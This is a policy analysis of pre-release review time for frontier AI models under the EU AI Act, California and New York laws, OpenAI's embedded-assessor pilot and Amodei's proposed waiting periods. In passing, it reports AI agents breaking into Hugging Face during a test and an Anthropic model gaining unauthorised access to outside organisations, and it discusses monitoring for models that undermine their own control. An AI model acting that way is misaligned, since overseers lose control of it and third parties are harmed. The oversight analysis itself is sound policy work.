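A company that has signed the code must allow adequate time. The figure is only an example, so a company that allowed ten days would not automatically break the code. It could argue that the tests were routine or that the evaluators knew the model's predecessor well, but it would have to make that argument to the AI Office, because the Model Report must describe the access and other resources that evaluators received. The words "at least" and "most" also make it hard to treat a few days as normal. Apollo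 Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than the example, but this does not prove that OpenAI broke the code, because other evaluators may have had longer.

The company has to complete the assessment before release, so the 20 days should fall before release too. But the code does not require the 20 days to come after the last important change to the model.

The code is equally flexible about depth of access. Evaluators should get the model's reasoning, its internal computations and a helpful-only version "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke in October 2026 about giving companies guidance on evaluations and the time they need. If the Commission treated 20 days as the expected minimum for major new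 models, a company would find a shorter period much harder to defend.

Outside evaluators have no veto under the code. A company may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable by its own criteria.

### What the Commission can do

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

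Article 92, in the European Commission's text, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The article does not limit evaluations to models already on the market, and Stan says the power covers models before release. But the article does not stop a company from releasing a model while officials are testing it.

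The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights and source code, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Published accounts of UK AISI's work in 2026 describe no access this extensive. The Commission sets the deadline for access case by case.

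Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This emergency power has been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

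This power is the closest any of these laws comes to a veto, but the Commission can use it only in an emergency. Officials must make at least a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act. To act before the launch, they also need evidence, most of which is in the Model Report, and they may not receive that report until launch day. Still, a company can read the conditions for such an order in advance, which Anthropic could not do before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5.

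The AI Office also needs enough people to use these powers in the few weeks before a launch. The experts who led the drafting praised its technical staff in their July 2025 statement, but said they were too few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. The experts wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data, and went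 to more than 30 companies.

In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests on the same safety topics to OpenAI and Anthropic. These may be the August requests or later ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient.

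Legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies to these incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the dispute could help settle how much authority the Commission has before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48. If she is right, officials can ask questions before a release.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not evaluated a model, fined a developer or blocked a release under these powers. The companies' unpublished answers on external evaluation could show how long outside testers had with each model, information missing from most of the 2025 and 2026 cases.

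### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

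This report must be public by the day of deployment, and no official has to approve it. Under SB 53, making a model available to outside users counts as deployment, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A limited release to trusted partners can therefore make the report due before general release. OpenAI's two-stage release of GPT-5.6 shows how useful this could be, since the company published a first system card 13 days before general release.

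Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A quarterly summary could reach officials before a particular model's release only by coincidence.

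SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework promised evaluators 20 business days and the company gave them only five, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. Companies have mostly avoided such promises, so the attorney general has little to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. As amended, it resembles SB 53 in requiring publication by the time of deployment, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this prohibition. Under it, the developer would still have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could have challenged the decision to release.

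Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. How much they help before a release depends on when they take place and what they cover. If a company skips a test it promised for a March launch, an auditor could discover this before the launch in January, but could only report it afterward in September.

Two other California bills cover outside reviewers of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. Neither version required a review before release. SB 813 could still have influenced release schedules, because a developer that wanted legal protection from the day of release would need certification by then. But a developer could release a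 model without certification, even if the certifier had refused it.

### One release under all the laws

Suppose a company plans to release a large new model in Europe and the United States on Wednesday, March 1, 2028. It has signed the European code and is writing its first framework. On October 4, 2027 it reserves the computers for training and realises that the model will pass the EU threshold. Leaving public holidays aside, its latest dates are:

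| Latest date | What is due | Who receives it | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2027 | EU notification | European Commission | 135 days |
| November 22, 2027 | Safety framework, approved by November 15 | AI Office | 100 days |
| February 2, 2028 | Model, if the company follows the code's example of 20 business days | External evaluators | 20 business days |
| March 1, 2028 | Model Report or interim report | AI Office | None |
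| March 1, 2028 | Transparency reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public | None |
| March 22, 2028 | Full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts the delay | AI Office | 15 business days after release |

The Illinois audit is missing from the table because its date would not depend on this release.

Only the first two duties give a public authority any time before release, and neither gives it access to the model. The Commission could ask for documents in November and, if the answers were insufficient, demand access in January, which would leave several weeks for testing. But it has no duty to do so, and the company need not disclose in its notification that it is planning a March release. An established company would already have given the AI Office its framework, so the notification might be the only new document that officials received before launch.

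On February 28, an outside evaluator finds a way round the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Under the European code, the company has to use the result to reassess whether the risk is acceptable. If it decides the risk is acceptable, it can release the model the next morning and explain its reasoning in the Model Report. In California, it would have to include the evaluator's involvement and the risk assessment in its public summary. Neither state nor European officials get extra time because of the finding. If the evaluator told the Commission directly, officials would have two days to establish an apparent infringement and order an interim measure.

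### Whether disclosure is enough

A strong argument for disclosure laws is that a company can release a model as soon as it has done the required work, without waiting for an overworked agency. This matters when developers replace their models every few weeks. If an office could review only one model a month, a harmless update might wait behind a dangerous flagship model, and customers would have to wait for the update's improvements to safeguards as well as capabilities.

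Disclosure rules also adapt more easily. The European code calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations instead of listing tests, so companies are supposed to update their methods as models improve. A fixed list of tests in a statute would have become outdated in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra beat a UK AISI simulation that the institute had expected to last for months.

Penalties can give companies a reason to report results truthfully and follow their own frameworks, because violations risk a fine and a public record. How much a fine deters depends on its size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to fall under its stricter rules. The European maximum of 3% of turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

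The main weakness of a pure disclosure law is that a company can comply by truthfully reporting a poor review. OpenAI would have complied by reporting how little time Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. Readers learned of it on launch day, too late to ask for another week of testing. A fine after release also can't undo the harm if someone has already used the model in an attack.

Having to disclose outside testing may still affect release dates indirectly, because companies may schedule more of it. Little public evidence shows this so far, and the short tests in 2026 suggest that any effect is limited. The European code has gone furthest towards solving the problem, since it requires outside evaluation and treats four working weeks as normal. It would be more useful to officials if they received the Model Report two weeks before release. The company has to write the report before launch anyway,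 though an earlier deadline would also limit late changes to the model.

Neither the European law nor the state laws guarantee an authority a fixed period of access to a model. The European code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for evaluators. The Commission may learn of a model months before release, but not necessarily the release date. The AI Office must receive a detailed report by release, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts a delay. The Commission can demand the same depth of access that a company's employees have. In an emergency, it can also block a release if it finds an apparent infringement, but it is not publicly known to have done so. The state laws don't require companies to notify an authority in advance or get an official's approval to release a model.

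## Proposals to fix the time: embedded assessors, mandatory testing and waiting periods

In 2026, companies, lawmakers and researchers discussed three remedies for the lack of guaranteed review time. Reviewers could work inside a company all year, a law could require tests and let regulators block models that fail them, or companies could wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed all three.

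### Reviewers who work inside the company

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. On September 12, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

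Embedded assessors save the setup time that visiting evaluators lose. If a visiting team gets a model 15 days before launch and spends five days on contracts, accounts and tools, it has ten days left for tests. A team that already works at the company can use all 15, and it may have studied earlier checkpoints for months. It can also examine models that the company never releases, and internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

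Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A test of a finished model could hardly have shown this, because the finding concerns how the company works. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also have embedded staff at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

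On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and companies that ignore it face no legal penalty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor who visits once a year could satisfy that wording, so the commitment is much weaker than the one Altman had made 17 days earlier.

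### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research has the broadest task. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. Apollo plans to examine training, safety tests and internal use, and to publish two reports.

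METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will analyse models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work, and notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

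Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms for an embedded assessment. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

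Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but it may disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee.

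Apollo has similar rights to explain redactions but stricter rules on conversations. It may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

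### Whether the pilot keeps the pledge

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), reposted by HeadTopics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly would have good reason to stay silent.

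Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They argued that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. Their dispute with OpenAI gives them a reason to be critical, but the published terms support much of what they say. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

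A more serious gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task Amodei had listed for embedded evaluators. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal. The omission matters because California's attorney general sued OpenAI that same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo will see some behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged during internal use, which partly fills this gap.

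OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is true of the models, and no outside group is known to have had this kind of access to OpenAI's training runs before 2026. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why vetted assessors using company devices can't read the messages of the team whose work they are assessing.

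OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced the pilot, before Transluce had started. Apollo's four months should be more useful, since they are about twice as long as the gap between the general releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. But all four assessments concern alignment and monitoring, while the worst findings before the launches of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 concerned jailbreaks of safeguards that the companies had just finished. Four months of Apollo studying subversion would not give UK AISI any more time to attack such safeguards.

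A second assessment by Transluce, planned for about eight weeks in early 2027, would bring the work closer to release decisions. OpenAI has said it will share information on how test results influence those decisions. Even then, an assessor could only object. OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, so sending the findings to the board's committee could lead to a delay if the committee reads them in time and the board chooses to act.

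### Mandatory tests and a power to block

In his June 10 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants governments to have the power to block or reverse a model's release, which assessors lack. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground. A qualified third party would test each large model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could act on the basis of those tests, but its power would cover only these four risks, with protection against political favouritism.

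Anthropic published a legislative proposal on the same day. Quartz (2026) reported that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the EU's AI Act uses, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

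On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
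- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels if the developer's safety measures had not kept up.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* points out that Amodei gives no values for these capability levels. He would have a qualified agency set them. The main change since June is that a regulator could step in before release. In June, Amodei had proposed power over deployment, which would have come too late to help Hugging Face. A regulator with power over internal use could have required OpenAI to monitor the test or keep the models off the internet.

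Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. Both could affect release dates, because a state could require a longer review than the federal law does, and a company that launched despite a tester's warning would have to defend that choice in court.

### Who waits when the tests run late

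A law that requires testing must also settle what happens if the testers haven't finished by the planned release date. In June the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, commented on a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. The institute's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not have blocked a release under the framework, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The framework would therefore ensure a finished evaluation before release only if CAISI had enough staff to meet that deadline.

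A rough calculation shows how much staff this might take. The institute counts about five frontier developers. If each released a major model every eight weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, testers would receive about 32 models a year. One team spending four weeks on each model could test 13. The other 19 would reach customers without a finished review or, if the law made developers wait, be added to a queue that grew every year. Three teams could keep up if launches were evenly spread, but they rarely are.

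Three teams is a small number for a government, although each would need secure computers and people with rare skills. The institute suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Amodei would accept either. Private assessors could hire more quickly, but if developers choose and pay them, an assessor who often asks for more time may lose business.

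The threshold also affects how long a review takes. An October draft of a federal bill reportedly set it at $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nobody can observe such harm before release, so testers would have to infer it from results such as a successful attack on a simulated network. Two careful teams could disagree about whether that attack would cost $100 million or $2 billion in the real world, and a company and a regulator could then spend the weeks before launch arguing about the estimate. An agency could avoid much of this dispute by deciding in advance which test results count as crossing the threshold.

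Neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, had led to binding rules by the end of November. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a law. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto any bill they pass.

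Some critics object to the regulator itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam overlooks the June essay's call for protection against arbitrary decisions. The danger he describes also exists without a new law. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market under export rules that were not written for AI models. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic more protection.

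thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has the opposite worry, that mandatory tests would change little. The leading companies already test their models and invite outsiders to do so. A company determined to game a required risk report could probably do it, he argues, and Anthropic has already shown that a company can write one safety document for the law and follow another in practice. That is why the power to block matters more than the duty to test. A duty alone would mostly formalise what happened in 2026, when companies received bad results and made the final decision themselves.

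### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's proposed waiting periods address recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In the full form of this process, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei believes current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. If each new model immediately began work on the next, people might have no time to study one before it produced another.

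Anthropic is therefore trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that Anthropic must first have confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

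These waiting periods would help reviewers only if the company also gave them the model and postponed the release, and the waiting periods require neither. A company could sell a model to millions of customers on the first of the 14 days and still comply, as long as its own researchers did not use the model to improve the next one. It could also keep the model from every outside tester for the whole 90 days.

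The wait also delays development by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast, then in a wait of *W* days they do work that would have taken *W/s* days with the new model. They therefore lose *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the next model takes longer than the wait to develop.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
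|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The near doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic seems to reflect all AI help, so the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller. If so, Anthropic's 14 days currently set it back less than a week per model. The rule would cause longer delays as models took over more of the research, which is when slowing it would matter most.

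The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that after self-improvement takes off, Anthropic needs six more generations of its models to reach an extremely dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, enough time for a government to respond. Amodei answers that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the period. But two weeks is one day less than METR had to test o3, a much weaker model.

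The exemption for safety research is another weakness. Some work, such as teaching a model to stay within its instructions, improves both its safety and its usefulness, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless the software enforces them. An embedded assessor with access to records of which model each team used could check compliance, which would make this remedy more credible.

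### Anthropic's delays in autumn 2026

On November 30, Amodei also disclosed three delays at Anthropic. The company had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

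News reports sometimes confused these measures. Johnson, for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release, although that model did not yet exist. The training delay gave Anthropic time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but it gives outside reviewers no extra days with a finished model. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if progress is too slow by January.

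The paused releases are more relevant to external review. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June while UK AISI was still attacking its classifiers, and it now seems to be holding models back because of a similar weakness. During the pause, outside testers could attack each improved version before customers received it. The pause lasts until the classifiers meet Anthropic's own standard, and the company has given no end date. Amodei's published remarks on the pause don't mention outside testers.

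Outsiders cannot verify the training delay either. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew the original November date, and that the company kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic had told investors about the delay in a stock market filing on October 26, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The filing makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it does not show that six weeks was more than Anthropic would have needed anyway. Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could drop them without breaking a promise.

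### What it costs to wait

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, provides a way to measure this. The median model stays at the top of its index for about seven weeks. Suppose a company has a leading model ready on March 1, and a rival will overtake it 49 days later, on April 19, whatever the company does. This is what a delay to the release would cost:

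| Delay | New release date | Share of the seven-week lead | Time left at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | March 31 | 61% | 19 days |
| 60 days | April 30 | 122% | None, 11 days too late |
| 90 days | May 30 | 184% | None, 41 days too late |

The first row also shows roughly the effect of adding the European code's 20 business days to the existing schedule. A company that waited 60 days on its own would never lead. These figures are medians, so half of all leads are even shorter. A company that has to accept the delay alone therefore has a clear reason to give reviewers days instead of months.

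The figures overstate the commercial damage. Not all customers switch when a rival scores slightly higher, and the next model at the top may come from the same company. Part of the review can also happen while engineers finish the product. If a company gives outside reviewers the model when it begins two weeks of its own final checks, a review of 20 business days delays the launch by two weeks instead of four.

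Most of the loss disappears if everyone waits. With a 30-day review for both companies, the first would release its model on March 31 and the rival on May 19, so the first would still lead for 49 days. Customers would get each model a month later, but neither company would gain an advantage over the other from the delay. This is the best argument for a law over voluntary delays. While Anthropic was holding back models, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that is more careful than its rivals loses sales and may have less influence over the industry's standards as a result.

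### China, large companies and the length of the wait

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to half of that lead. Critics of pacing argue that the United States would slow itself down for a rival's benefit, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* agrees that any practical plan needs a policy towards China.

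The objection is much weaker against a review before release, because the model already exists and its developer, American agencies and selected defenders can use it while the public waits. The United States loses sales and everyday productivity during those weeks but keeps the capability. A Chinese company could win customers in the meantime, but that commercial loss is smaller than the loss of a military or scientific lead.

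A waiting period does slow the development of the next model, so the objection applies to it more directly. By the calculation above, a 90-day wait sets development back 18 days per generation if each new model speeds up research by a quarter. The lost time would add up to 90 days after five generations. It would rise steeply if models started to do most of the research, and a government would then have to weigh a shrinking lead against the risk of losing control of its own systems.

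Amodei would protect the lead by other means, such as export controls on chips, tighter security and action against companies that copy American models through distillation. He also wants a deal with China that includes testing before release and a speed limit on self-improvement. The controls could make up for some lost time, though nobody can say how much. A deal would be better, but outsiders can't yet check whether Anthropic has used a new model for research, and checking a foreign company would be harder.

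Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can afford. Le Pogam argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. The proposal's thresholds partly address this, since they would exempt a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget. But a 30-day delay could threaten the survival of a company just above the thresholds if it had one product and borrowed money, while OpenAI or Google could keep selling older models. A fixed deadline for regulators and free testing for newly covered companies would reduce this disadvantage without weakening the review.

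Those who find the proposals too weak and those who find them too burdensome disagree partly because they have different lengths of time in mind. Fourteen days inside one company is a small burden but also changes little. Four weeks is more than half of the seven-week lead, but a mandatory review of that length would set each company back far less than that share suggests, provided that its rivals faced the same review. It would also give testers more time than any of them is known to have had with a near-final model in the 2025 and 2026 cases.

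OpenAI's embedded assessors have no announced right to advance notice of a release. Apollo has four months inside the company and Transluce six weeks, but neither period is tied to a launch or reserved for a near-final model. Depending on the group, the assessors can see selected checkpoints, raw reasoning, training data and internal test results, but not the company's Slack messages. They cannot delay a release, although Transluce can take its concerns to a board committee. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a release, but his June outline sets no minimum time for testing. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not give outside reviewers access to a model or any power over its release date.
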